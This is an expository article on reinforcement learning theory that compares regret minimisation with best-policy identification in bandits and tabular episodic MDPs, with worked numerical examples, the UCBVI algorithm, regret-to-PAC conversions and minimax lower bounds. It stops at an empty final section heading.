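# Regret minimisation and policy identification in reinforcement learning theory

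## The two goals and how each is measured

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, the learner, works out how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Theorists judge a learner either by the total reward it loses while it is still learning, called regret, or by the number of trials it needs before it can name a near-optimal policy. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation, and the task of naming a near-optimal one is called policy identification.

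The right measure depends on whether bad trials do harm during testing. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates this with two examples. In a trial on severely ill patients, the people testing the treatments also need a cure, so every wrong treatment counts. A cosmetics firm can test how well several creams moisturise the skin before choosing one to sell. Testing the poor formulas costs it almost nothing, so it needs to care only about the quality of the cream it sells. The paper was motivated by computer Go, where a program has a fixed amount of computing time to simulate its possible moves, and simulating a bad move takes no longer than simulating a good one.

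### Bandits

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which the two goals differ. In each round, the learner chooses one of A options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn from its own probability distribution, which the learner does not know. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine.

Write μᵢ for the average reward of arm i and μ⋆ for the highest of these averages. The gap of arm i is Δᵢ = μ⋆ − μᵢ, the expected loss from pulling it once. If the learner pulls arm i a total of Tᵢ times in n rounds, its regret is

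Rₙ = Σᵢ Δᵢ Tᵢ.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) calls the expectation of this sum the pseudo-regret, because it compares average rewards rather than individual draws. Simple regret is the gap of the arm the learner recommends at the end, regardless of how much reward it lost while learning. If two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, a learner that pulls each arm 500 times has a regret of 500 × 0.1 = 50. If it then recommends the better arm, its simple regret is zero.

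To keep regret low, a learner must both explore arms it knows little about and exploit the arm that has given the best rewards so far. Thompson raised this problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, and Robbins gave it the form above in 1952. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit Lai and Robbins (1985) with pioneering the analysis of regret. Lai and Robbins used an early form of optimism, in which the learner raises every uncertain estimate to the top of its plausible range and then chooses the arm with the highest value.

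### Episodic decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states to the bandit problem, so an action affects both the current reward and the next state. In the episodic version, the process restarts after every H steps. At step h the learner observes one of S states, takes one of A actions, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a), which is unknown to the learner and depends only on the step, state and action. "Tabular" means that S and A are small enough for a table with one entry per state-action pair. A bandit is the special case with one state and H = 1, where an action has no effect on the next round.

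A policy π fixes an action, or a random choice among actions, for every state and step. Its value V(π) is the total reward it earns on average in an episode, and V⋆ is the highest value of any policy. Two further quantities describe the best that is possible from the middle of an episode. V⋆ₕ(s) is the expected reward from step h onwards, starting in state s and acting optimally. The Q-value Q⋆ₕ(s, a) is the same, except that the learner must take action a first. They satisfy the Bellman equations

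Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′), and V⋆ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q⋆ₕ(s, a),

where rₕ(s, a) is the average immediate reward, the sum runs over next states s′, and the value after step H is zero. Anyone who knew the transition probabilities and rewards could solve these equations by starting at the last step and working backwards.

Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2022), in *Beyond No Regret*, use two more definitions that much of the later argument depends on. The gap Δₕ(s, a) = V⋆ₕ(s) − Q⋆ₕ(s, a) is the expected loss from taking action a in state s at step h and acting optimally afterwards. The reachability Wₕ(s) is the highest probability, over all policies, of being in state s at step h.

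A small example, adapted from one of theirs with numbers added, illustrates all of this. Every episode has two steps and begins in state s₀. In s₀, action a leads to state s₁ with probability 0.9 and to state s₂ with probability 0.1, while action b always leads to s₂. The first step gives no reward. At the second step, the mean rewards in s₁ are 0.8 for action a and 0.6 for b. In s₂, they are 0.3 for a and 0.5 for b.

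Backward induction gives a best value of 0.8 in s₁ and 0.5 in s₂. In s₀, action a is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 and action b is worth 0.5, so b has a gap of 0.27. The inferior action in each of the other two states has a gap of 0.2. The reachability of s₁ is 0.9. The reachability of s₂ is 1 because b always leads there, although the optimal policy visits it in only one episode in ten. The deterministic policies compare as follows.

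| Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Value | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | b | 0.77 | 0 |
| a | a | a | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| a | b | b | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| a | b | a | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| b | either | b | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| b | either | a | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The last column follows a rule. In any state, a policy's shortfall is the gap of the action it takes plus its expected shortfall from the next state onwards. Unrolling this over the episode gives

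V⋆ − V(π) = Σ wₕ(s, a) Δₕ(s, a),

where wₕ(s, a) is the probability that π takes action a in state s at step h, and the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. A mistake in s₂ alone therefore costs 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 when the policy starts with a, and ten times that when it starts with b.

### Regret, simple regret and identification

If the learner plays policy πₖ in episode k, its regret over K episodes is

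Reg(K) = Σₖ [V⋆ − V(πₖ)].

Simple regret is V⋆ − V(π̂), where π̂ is the policy it recommends at the end.

Regret and simple regret can rank learners in opposite orders. Suppose two learners play the example for 1,000 episodes, and both already know what to do in s₀ and s₁. The explorer starts each of its first 100 episodes with b to compare the actions in s₂, trying each 50 times. It then plays the optimal policy for the remaining 900 episodes and recommends it. Its regret is 50 × 0.27 + 50 × 0.47 = 37, and its simple regret is zero. The stayer takes action a everywhere in every episode and recommends that policy. Its regret is only 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, but its simple regret is 0.02. The stayer's regret would overtake the explorer's only after episode 1,850.

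Simple regret, as Bubeck and colleagues set it up, assumes that an outside signal ends exploration and that the learner must have a recommendation ready when it comes. In identification, the learner decides when to stop. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define a method as (ε, δ)-PAC for best-policy identification if the policy it returns falls short of the optimum by ε or more with probability at most δ. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where δ governs the "probably" and ε the "approximately". The sample complexity is the number of episodes τ before the learner stops. A useful guarantee has to hold for every MDP in some class, because a program that always recommended the same policy, without looking at any data, would pass on a single problem where that policy happened to be right.

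An identification method has three parts, which Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, set out:

- The sampling rule chooses the policy to play in the next episode, given the data so far.
- The stopping rule decides whether those data suffice.
- The recommendation rule names the policy. Kone and Jamieson's own rule picks the one that would be optimal if the observed frequencies and average rewards were the true ones.

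*Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies methods that add a stopping rule to an optimistic sampling rule, a kind of rule mostly proposed for keeping regret low. A large part of the dispute over the two goals is about whether optimistic sampling is a good way to explore when regret no longer matters.

In the example, ε determines how much the learner has to learn. At ε = 0.05, the policy that errs only in s₂ is good enough, so the learner can ignore that state as long as it knows to start with action a. At ε = 0.01, only the optimal policy is good enough.

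Identification in MDPs goes back to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Fiechter, 1994), which adapted Leslie Valiant's PAC model of learning from examples. Fiechter's learner could reset the environment to a fixed initial state at any time, and had to produce a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. It did so in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and the remaining parameters. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) removed the reset and had the learner explore the environment in one continuous run.

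Kearns and Singh's main theorem covers both goals. When all rewards count equally, the learner's own average reward comes within ε of what the best policy achieves, among policies that settle down within a given time. Under discounting, when later rewards count for less, the learner halts and outputs a policy that is near-optimal from the state it has reached. Kearns and Singh changed the goal for the discounted case because early losses weigh most there and cannot be made up later, whereas an average recovers from "youthful mistakes".

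### The mistake bound that shares the name

A different guarantee also goes by the name PAC. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, let the learner run for ever and count its mistakes, meaning the episodes in which it plays a policy worse than ε-optimal:

N(ε) = the number of episodes k with V⋆ − V(πₖ) > ε.

A learner is (ε, δ)-PAC in this sense if, with probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) stays below some polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Domingues and colleagues call this property PAC-MDP and cite Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis for it. That literature also uses "sample complexity" for the number of mistakes, which can be confusing, so "PAC mistake bound" is a safer name.

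A mistake bound limits the total number of mistakes without requiring the learner to stop or recommend a policy. The mistakes can happen at any time, and the learner need not know which episodes they were in. An identification guarantee leads directly to a mistake bound. If the learner identifies a policy and then plays it forever, with probability at least 1 − δ all its mistakes occur during exploration, so a bound on the length of exploration also bounds the number of mistakes. Going from a mistake bound to identification is less direct, because the learner cannot tell from a bound on the total when it has made its last mistake.

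Dann and colleagues criticise both regret and the mistake bound. A learner can satisfy the mistake bound while losing ε/2 in every episode, and many algorithms behave similarly because they stop improving once they have an ε-optimal policy. The stayer, for example, never makes a mistake at ε = 0.05, but it never learns the right action in s₂. Regret, by contrast, doesn't distinguish a few severe losses from many slight ones. A regret of 20 could come from 1,000 episodes at a loss of 0.02, or from about 43 episodes of the worst policy in the table. In drug treatment, that is the difference between frequent minor side effects and a few severe complications.

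### Worst-case and instance-dependent bounds

Guarantees for both goals can be worst-case or instance-dependent. A worst-case, or minimax, bound holds for every problem of a given size. An instance-dependent bound uses features of the particular problem, such as its gaps, and is smaller when the problem is easy.

Bandits show how far apart the two can be. Lai and Robbins considered learners that do tolerably well on every bandit, in the sense that they pull each inferior arm fewer than nᶜ times in the long run for any power c > 0, however small. For arms that pay either 0 or 1, the regret of such a learner must eventually grow at least as fast as

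ln n × Σᵢ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ⋆),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily data can tell two averages apart. With averages of 0.6 and 0.5 and a million rounds, this comes to about 68. The worst-case bound for A arms is of order √(nA), which here is about 1,400.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Pulling an arm with gap Δ adds at most nΔ to the regret over n rounds. A good learner stops pulling the arm after about ln n/Δ² pulls, which limits the regret from it to about ln n/Δ. Regret is therefore small when Δ is large, because the learner soon stops pulling the arm, and when Δ is tiny, because each pull loses little. The worst gap lies in between, near √(ln n/n), where both expressions equal √(n ln n), though better algorithms remove the logarithm.

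For episodic MDPs, Domingues and colleagues proved worst-case lower bounds for both goals from a single family of hard problems. In these, one action, in one state, at one step, slightly raises the chance of reaching a state that pays for the rest of the episode. The learner has to find it among roughly HSA candidates. Because the prize is worth up to order H, an advantage of ε in value corresponds to a change in probability of only about ε/H, and detecting so small a change takes about H²/ε² trials per candidate. Multiplying the two gives H³SA/ε². Their theorem states that any (ε, δ)-PAC identification method needs, on some MDP, an average of at least

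(1/3456) × (H³SA/ε²) × log(1/δ)

episodes, provided that ε ≤ H/24, H ≥ 4, δ ≤ 1/16 and the episode is long enough relative to the number of states. The corresponding bound on regret is of order √(H³SAK). Both lose one factor of H inside the expression when the transition probabilities are the same at every step.

Such results are more useful for showing how the required number of episodes scales than for predicting it. For 8 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression without its constant gives 9.6 million episodes, but once the constant is included, the theorem guarantees only that some problem needs about 2,800.

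The best achievable worst-case regret is now known up to a constant factor, at least in long runs. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) gave the first algorithm whose expected regret is of order √(H³SAK) for large enough K, without the logarithmic factors in all earlier methods' regret. A corollary gives an identification method that matches the lower bound up to constants in some regimes.

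Much recent work on identification has moved to instance-dependent analysis because, as Kone and Jamieson note, many MDPs need far fewer samples than the worst case suggests. Gaps matter much as they do in bandits, since telling apart two actions whose values differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² tries. Reachability has no counterpart in bandits. Low reachability makes a state harder to sample, but it also limits the harm from mistakes there. A state with reachability 0.001 takes at least 1,000 episodes per visit on average, whatever policy the learner uses. But a wrong action there lowers a policy's value by at most 0.001 times the gap, so for many values of ε the learner can ignore the state.

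### Three ways to collect data

All the definitions so far assume that the learner plays live episodes and must reach a state to learn about it. *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs* (2022) contrasts this "forward" model with the generative model, a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action. With a simulator, the learner in the two-step example could query s₂ directly, and Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that such access removes the need for deliberate exploration. Regret also has little meaning in this setting, because the learner doesn't collect rewards along the way. A method for live episodes still works on a simulator, as *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a reading list of early papers, notes when it sorts results by type of access. The reverse does not hold, so a sample complexity proved for a simulator may not be achievable in live play.

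In reward-free exploration, the learner plays live episodes without seeing rewards. It must then use the data it collected to produce a near-optimal policy for whatever reward function it is given. Ménard, Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, treat this task alongside ordinary identification, where the learner sees rewards from one fixed function as it explores. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states that preparing for every possible reward function in the tabular case takes more data by a factor of S, the number of states, which would mean roughly eight times the data in a problem with eight states. An engineer who expects to set many tasks in the same environment may still need less data overall, since one round of exploration serves them all.

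### Three views of how the goals relate

One view is that a low-regret learner serves both goals. It must play good policies most of the time to keep its regret low, so recommending one of the policies it played yields a good recommendation. This is called the regret-to-PAC conversion. Wagenmaker and colleagues accept that it achieves the best possible worst-case rate, but they argue that identification needs its own way of exploring, because on particular problems a learner that avoids losses may take far longer than necessary to identify a good policy. Part of this disagreement is about whether worst-case or problem-specific bounds matter more. Others look for a single guarantee or objective that covers both goals, as Dann and colleagues do with Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of mistakes at every accuracy ε at once.

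## The case that a low-regret learner serves both goals

In the worst case, a learner designed to keep its regret low also identifies a good policy in nearly the fewest episodes possible. The argument uses an optimistic, low-regret algorithm, a way to recommend a policy based on its run, and lower bounds showing that no method could do much better at either task.

### Optimism and UCBVI

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the standard algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). Their version assumes the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The version below, which follows Zamir and colleagues, lets them differ between steps. In both, the learner knows the rewards in advance and learns only the transitions. Each episode goes as follows.

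1. For every step h, state s and action a, the learner counts its visits so far, Nₕ(s, a), and the number of those visits that led to each next state, Nₕ(s, a, s′).
2. It estimates the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies, P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) = Nₕ(s, a, s′) / Nₕ(s, a).
3. It computes a bonus bₕ(s, a) that shrinks as the visits accumulate. In the simpler of Azar and colleagues' two versions, the bonus is 7HL/√N, where L is a logarithm that grows slowly with the length of the run and with the confidence required.
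4. Starting at the last step and working backwards, it solves the Bellman equations with the estimated transitions and the bonuses: Q̄ₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) + bₕ(s, a), and V̄ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q̄ₕ(s, a). It caps Q̄ₕ at H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps can give. A pair it has never visited gets the cap.
5. It plays the episode greedily, taking the action with the highest Q̄ₕ in each state it reaches, and adds the new transitions to its data.

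The planning in step 4 takes about as much computation as solving an MDP whose transitions are known.

The two-step example shows the effect of the bonus. Suppose the learner already knows that s₁ is worth 0.8 and s₂ is worth 0.5, so only the transitions out of s₀ are uncertain. The bonus is 0.5/√N, to keep the arithmetic simple. The learner has tried action a 16 times and reached s₁ in 14 of them, so its estimate for a is 0.76, which the bonus raises to 0.89. It has tried b once and reached s₂, so its estimate for b is 0.5, which the bonus raises to 1.0. It therefore plays b, even though b has the lower estimate. The second try lowers b's estimate plus bonus to 0.85, and the learner goes back to a. In the long run it tries b only four times, because b's total is then 0.75, below a's true value of 0.77.

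To see why this keeps regret low, suppose the bonuses are large enough that V̄ never falls below V⋆. The proof that this holds with high probability works backwards through the episode. After the last step both values are zero. If V̄ is at least V⋆ at step h + 1, the bonus at step h makes up for the error in the estimated transitions, so V̄ is at least V⋆ at step h too. The loss in episode k then satisfies

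V⋆ − V(πₖ) ≤ V̄ₖ − V(πₖ),

where V̄ₖ is the optimistic value at the start of the episode. Both terms on the right are values of the same policy, one in the learner's optimistic model and the other in the real MDP. They can differ only through the bonuses and the estimation errors at the pairs that the policy visits. So if the learner loses a lot in an episode, it must have been following a policy that leads to pairs it knows little about, and each visit to such a pair shrinks the bonus there.

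Adding up the bonuses gives the size of the regret. Ignoring logarithms, the nth visit to a given combination of step, state and action contributes about H/√n, and N visits contribute at most 2H√N. There are HSA combinations and HK visits over K episodes. The total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, with K/(SA) to each combination, which gives

HSA × 2H√(K/(SA)) = 2√(H⁴SAK).

Azar and colleagues remove a factor of √H with a tighter bonus. The simple bonus allows for any next-state value between 0 and H, while theirs uses the estimated variance of that value. The H variances in an episode sum, on average, to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most H², whereas bounding each one separately by H² would give H³. The regret is then of order √(H³SAK), up to logarithms. The analysis also removes a factor of √S relative to UCRL2, an earlier optimistic algorithm, because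 it bounds the error in a single value rather than in a list of S transition probabilities.

Random exploration can be far worse. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a "combination lock", in which a learner gets no reward until it has chosen the right action H/2 times in a row. A common approach is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. Before the first reward all actions look equally good, so this learner opens the lock with probability at most A^(−H/2) per episode. With 4 actions and 20 steps, that is about one episode in a million. Until then it has high regret and no basis for recommending a policy, so the choice of exploration method matters for both goals. Jin and colleagues add optimistic bonuses to Q-learning, which updates a table of Q-values without estimating any transitions. With their better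 bonus, its regret is of order √(H⁴SAK) in long runs, again up to logarithms.

### From low regret to one good policy

Jin and colleagues turn low regret into a recommendation by running the learner for K episodes and recommending one of its K policies, chosen uniformly at random. The recommendation's expected shortfall is therefore the expected regret divided by K.

Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative reaches ε with probability at most its average divided by ε. If the expected regret is at most √(CK), then

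P(V⋆ − V(π̂) ≥ ε) ≤ √(CK)/(εK) = (1/ε) √(C/K).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for K gives

K = C/(ε²δ²).

For UCBVI, C is H³SA up to logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues state the result for a success probability of 2/3, so δ = 1/3. The factor 1/δ² is then only 9, and the number of episodes is of order H³SA/ε². The derivation depends on a worst-case regret bound, and instance-dependent bounds do not convert as well.

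The learner draws a policy at random instead of recommending its last one because the regret bound limits only the total loss, and the learner may have been trying out a poor action in the last episode. It also can't simply pick the policy from its highest-reward episode, since the reward in a single episode is partly luck.

The conversion also works in the other direction, but less well. A learner can use an identification method to find an ε-optimal policy and then play that policy for the rest of the run. If exploration takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε², a smaller ε means more losses while exploring and fewer afterwards. The best balance gives regret that grows as K^(2/3) in the number of episodes K, whereas UCBVI's grows as K^(1/2). Over a million episodes, ignoring all other factors, these rates give regret of 10,000 and 1,000. This favours starting from a low-regret learner,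 since its conversion keeps the best possible dependence on ε.

Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* that the weakness is the dependence on δ. A learner might lose ε in a fraction δ of its episodes and nothing in the others. Its average loss would be δε, but a policy drawn at random from those it played would be bad with probability δ. The average loss therefore has to fall to δε. Since it falls as 1/√K over K episodes, making it 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many episodes.

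Consider a problem with 5 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, so H³SA = 5,000. Let ε be 0.5, a tenth of the largest possible reward in an episode, and let δ be 0.01. If we set all constants to 1 and ignore logarithms in the regret bound, the conversion needs 5,000/(0.25 × 0.0001) = 200 million episodes. At δ = 1/3, it needs 180,000.

### Two repairs

One remedy is for the learner to return a mixture of all K policies, which draws one of them uniformly at random at the start of each episode and follows it. The mixture's shortfall is exactly Reg(K)/K, so Markov's inequality is not needed. If the regret is at most √(CK log(1/δ)) with probability 1 − δ, the mixture is ε-optimal with the same probability after C log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, or about 92,000 in the example.

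A mixture is a weaker output than a single policy because it only has to be good on average. If the best policy earns 5, a mixture in which a tenth of the policies earn nothing and the rest are optimal has a shortfall of 0.5. It meets the target, but on average one use in ten earns nothing. The user must also store all K policies. As Zamir and colleagues note, most work on identification requires a single policy.

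The other remedy does return a single policy. Kaufmann and colleagues proposed it, and Zamir and colleagues give a full proof for their own algorithm. The learner makes several independent runs, draws one candidate policy from each, tests the candidates in fresh episodes, and keeps the one with the highest average reward. Each run needs only a one-in-two chance of producing a good candidate, because each additional run halves the chance that they all fail. The number of runs therefore grows with log(1/δ).

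In the example, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Each run lasts 320,000 episodes, which brings the average regret down to √(5,000/320,000) = 0.125. By Markov's inequality, a randomly drawn policy has a shortfall of 0.25 or more with probability at most 1/2.
2. After seven runs, the probability that all seven candidates are this bad is at most 1/2⁷, or about 0.0078. This leaves about 0.0022 of the permitted failure probability for errors in testing.
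3. The learner plays each candidate for about 7,000 episodes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then guarantees that all seven estimates are within 0.125 of the true values, except with probability 0.0022.
4. The learner keeps the candidate with the highest estimate. Testing errors can make it worse than the best candidate by at most 2 × 0.125 = 0.25, so its total shortfall is at most 0.5.

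The seven runs take 2.24 million episodes and the tests about 49,000, for a total of about 2.3 million. Zamir and colleagues divide the permitted error differently. Their division would require eight longer runs and about 5.8 million episodes here, but the total scales the same way with ε and δ.

| Output | Episodes at δ = 0.01 | Episodes at δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| One policy drawn at random | 200 million | 2 trillion |
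| Mixture of all policies | 92,000 | 184,000 |
| Best of several tested candidates | 2.3 million | 4.6 million |

Restarting raises the regret because each run begins without the data from the previous ones. Seven runs of 320,000 episodes are guaranteed a total regret of at most 280,000, compared with about 106,000 for one run of the same total length. The ratio of these bounds is the square root of the number of runs, so it grows slowly as δ shrinks.

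These figures are far too optimistic as predictions because they set the constants to 1. Azar and colleagues' regret bound for unchanging transitions also includes the term 2,500H²S²AL², where L is about 26 here. For one run of 320,000 episodes, that term alone is more than 16 billion, although the regret cannot exceed 1.6 million.

### Adding a stopping rule

Another way to avoid the random draw is to keep the optimistic exploration and add a test for when to stop. Kaufmann and colleagues' BPI-UCRL computes both upper and lower bounds on every Q-value. It explores greedily according to the upper bounds, stops when the two bounds on the best value at the start of the episode differ by at most ε, and recommends the policy that is greedy for the lower bounds. When it stops, V⋆ is at most the upper bound and the recommended policy's value is at least the lower bound, so that policy is within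 ε of optimal. This holds with probability 1 − δ after a single run, without separately testing candidate policies.

BPI-UCRL needs on the order of H⁴SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² episodes. This is too many by a factor of H and, when ε is small, by a further factor that grows with S. BPI-UCBVI, from *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, builds on UCBVI and removes both extra factors. For small ε, it needs H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

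Kaufmann and colleagues also ran BPI-UCRL on a chain of 31 states, with the learner starting in the middle and the only reward at the right-hand end. Every move had a 10% chance of going the wrong way. BPI-UCRL concentrated on the half with the reward and stopped much sooner than their reward-free method, which explored both halves. Optimism can therefore save effort by ignoring parts of an MDP without reward. But the comparison is limited evidence for optimism as a way to identify a policy, because the reward-free method had to prepare for every possible reward, which is a harder task.

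### Why no method can do much better in the worst case

The last part of the argument is that these rates are close to the best possible, which rests on the two lower bounds of Domingues and colleagues. Their hard MDPs contain one slightly better choice among about HSA. The learner begins in a waiting state and decides when to leave. It then moves down a tree of states to a leaf and takes a final action, which leads with probability 1/2 to a state that gives reward for the rest of the episode, and otherwise to one that never does. For one combination of departure time, leaf and action, the probability of reaching the rewarding state is slightly above 1/2. Waiting loses no reward, because rewards begin only after the last possible departure.

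The factor log(1/δ) in the identification bound, H³SA log(1/δ)/ε², comes from comparing each of these MDPs with a reference MDP that has no special combination. When a given combination is special, the learner must favour it with probability at least 1 − δ. In the reference MDP, the learner can favour at most one combination. So for almost every combination, the learner needs data that distinguish the two MDPs, and it gets such data only from episodes in which it tries that combination. If the advantage is x, each try provides at most about 4x² units of information, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the learner needs about log(1/δ) units. It must collect this much for nearly all of the HSA combinations, and it can try only one per episode.

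The regret bound uses the same MDPs with a different advantage. Over K episodes the learner can try each combination about K/(HSA) times on average, which is too few to detect an advantage much below √(HSA/K). Missing an advantage of that size loses about H√(HSA/K) per episode, or √(H³SAK) in total. The exact theorem states that for any learner there is an MDP on which its expected regret is at least

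√(H³SAK)/(48√6),

provided that K is at least HSA and the episode is long enough relative to the number of states. For the earlier problem with 8 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this guarantees a regret of at least about 1,500 over a million episodes. The expression without its constant gives about 179,000.

UCBVI therefore has optimal worst-case regret, and the repaired conversion has optimal worst-case sample complexity, both up to constant and logarithmic factors when K is large and ε is small. An algorithm built only for identification cannot improve the worst-case sample complexity over MDPs of a given size by more than such factors.

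The hard MDPs also show why the two goals are compatible here. All the ordinary combinations have the same value, so trying one loses no more than trying another. A learner has to search through them whether or not its losses count. Wagenmaker and colleagues' objection is about other MDPs, where the most informative actions incur high regret and avoiding them slows identification.

### Removing the last logarithms

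UCBVI's expected regret exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about log K, which is nearly 14 at a million episodes. Zamir and colleagues trace this factor to the bonus, which contains a fixed factor of √log(K/δ) so that the estimates stay optimistic throughout the run. When optimism fails, the regret can be as high as HK, so a bound on expected regret requires δ to be about 1/K. The logarithm in the bonus is then of order log K on every visit, even to a state-action pair the learner has tried thousands of times. The bandit algorithm UCB has the same kind of bonus, and lower bounds show that its regret does have an extra logarithmic factor, so a better analysis alone would not remove it.

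Audibert and Bubeck had solved the bandit problem in 2009 with an algorithm named MOSS, whose logarithm shrinks as an arm accumulates pulls. Zamir and colleagues' algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, adapts this to MDPs. Apart from a term that matters mainly in early visits, its bonus is

√((64v/n) × log(B/(nv))), with B = HK/(SA),

where n is the number of visits and v is a deliberately high estimate of the variance of the next state's value. The logarithm never goes below 1. In the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, B is 125,000 for a run of a million episodes. If v were 1, the logarithm would be 11.7 at the first visit, 4.8 at the thousandth, and 1 from about the 46,000th onwards.

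With smaller bonuses, some estimates may fall below the true values, and the usual proof fails because it needs optimism at every step. Zamir and colleagues instead bound how much an underestimate can grow. It grows by a factor of at most about 1 + 1/(4H) each time it passes back a step, so it at most doubles over the episode. They then weight the underestimates by how often the optimal policy visits each state-action pair, so they only need to bound the average underestimate at each pair. A guarantee for all pairs at once would bring the logarithm back.

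The choice of B balances two sources of regret. Underestimates contribute about H²K/√B, which falls as B grows, while bonuses contribute about HSA√B + H²K/√B. At B = HK/(SA), every term is of order √(H³SAK). Zamir and colleagues credit ChatGPT with help on two refinements, the variance inside the logarithm and the limit on how underestimates spread.

Their theorem bounds the expected regret by a constant times

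√(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)².

The second term, the burn-in term, dominates in short runs. With constants set to 1, the first term exceeds it in the example only after about 235 billion episodes, so the result is about very long runs.

For identification, Zamir and colleagues apply the conversion with repeated runs and tests. Their Corollary 6.2 gives an (ε, δ)-PAC method that needs at most a constant times

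H³SA ℓ/ε² + H²ℓ²/ε² + H³S³A (log(eHSA))⁴ ℓ

episodes, where ℓ = log(2/δ) and e is the base of the natural logarithm. The first term matches Domingues and colleagues' lower bound. The second comes from testing the candidates and the third from the burn-in. The first term dominates, up to constants, when ε is at most 1/(S(log(eHSA))²) and δ is at least exp(−HSA). In this regime, repeated runs of a low-regret learner have a better worst-case guarantee than methods designed for identification, such as BPI-UCBVI, whose bounds include extra logarithms.

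The condition on δ hardly matters in practice, but the one on ε is strict. In the example, ε must be below about 0.0025, where the first term is about 4 billion episodes with constants set to 1. At ε = 0.5 the first term is only about 106,000 episodes, but the burn-in term is still about 4 billion. Zamir and colleagues note that for larger ε it can be better to convert a 2025 algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, which has extra logarithms in its regret but no burn-in. By the same calculation, the converted algorithm would need about 1.8 billion episodes.

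## The case that identification needs different exploration

When the most informative action is a poor one, a learner that keeps its regret low may not gather enough data to make a good recommendation. Bubeck and colleagues proved a version of this for bandits, and Wagenmaker and colleagues found a larger effect in MDPs.

### Regret and simple regret in bandits

Suppose that every arm pays either 0 or 1, and that a learner's expected regret after n rounds is at most C × f(n) on every such bandit. The constant C may depend on the bandit, but the function f may not. Now take any three or more arms whose average rewards all differ and are all below 1. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, for at least one ordering of these arms, the learner's expected simple regret is at least

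(Δ/2) × exp(−D f(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the two best arms and D is a constant that does not depend on n. This holds however the learner chooses its recommendation. The more slowly f grows, the larger this lower bound becomes, so a stronger guarantee on regret rules out a small simple regret.

The theorem refers to an ordering because a learner might pull the first arm in every round. If that arm happened to be the best, the learner's regret and simple regret would both be zero.

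The proof is about runs in which the best arm and the worst arm have both paid only zeros.

1. Imagine a second bandit in which the best arm never pays. The second-best arm, with average μ₂, is now the one to play. The regret guarantee covers this bandit too, so the learner pulls the dead arm at most C f(n)/μ₂ times on average. It pulls the worst arm, with average μ_w, at most C f(n)/(μ₂ − μ_w) times.
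2. An arm with average μ pays T zeros in a row with probability (1 − μ)^T. Since T is at most of order f(n) for both arms, the probability that both pay only zeros is at least exp(−D f(n)).
3. In such a run, nothing in the data distinguishes the best arm from the worst. If the two arms swapped places, the learner would make the same recommendation, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two orderings. A wrong recommendation loses at least Δ.

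UCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for bandits, has regret that grows as ln n. Since exp(−D ln n) = n^(−D), its simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n. Uniform sampling, which pulls all A arms equally often and then recommends the one with the highest average, has expected simple regret of at most

Σᵢ Δᵢ exp(−Δᵢ² n/A)

when n is a multiple of A. This falls exponentially, and no method can improve on exponential decay, because regret never exceeds n. To get this rate, a learner must give every arm a fixed share of the rounds, whereas UCB pulls each inferior arm only about ln n times.

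UCB has a parameter α that sets the size of its bonus, and raising it improves the guarantee for identification but weakens the one for cumulative regret. If the learner recommends the arm it has pulled most after n rounds, its simple regret is at most of order n^(−2(α−1)) for large enough n. Raising α from 2 to 3 improves this rate from n⁻² to n⁻⁴ but increases the bound on cumulative regret by 50%.

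### Why UCB can still win

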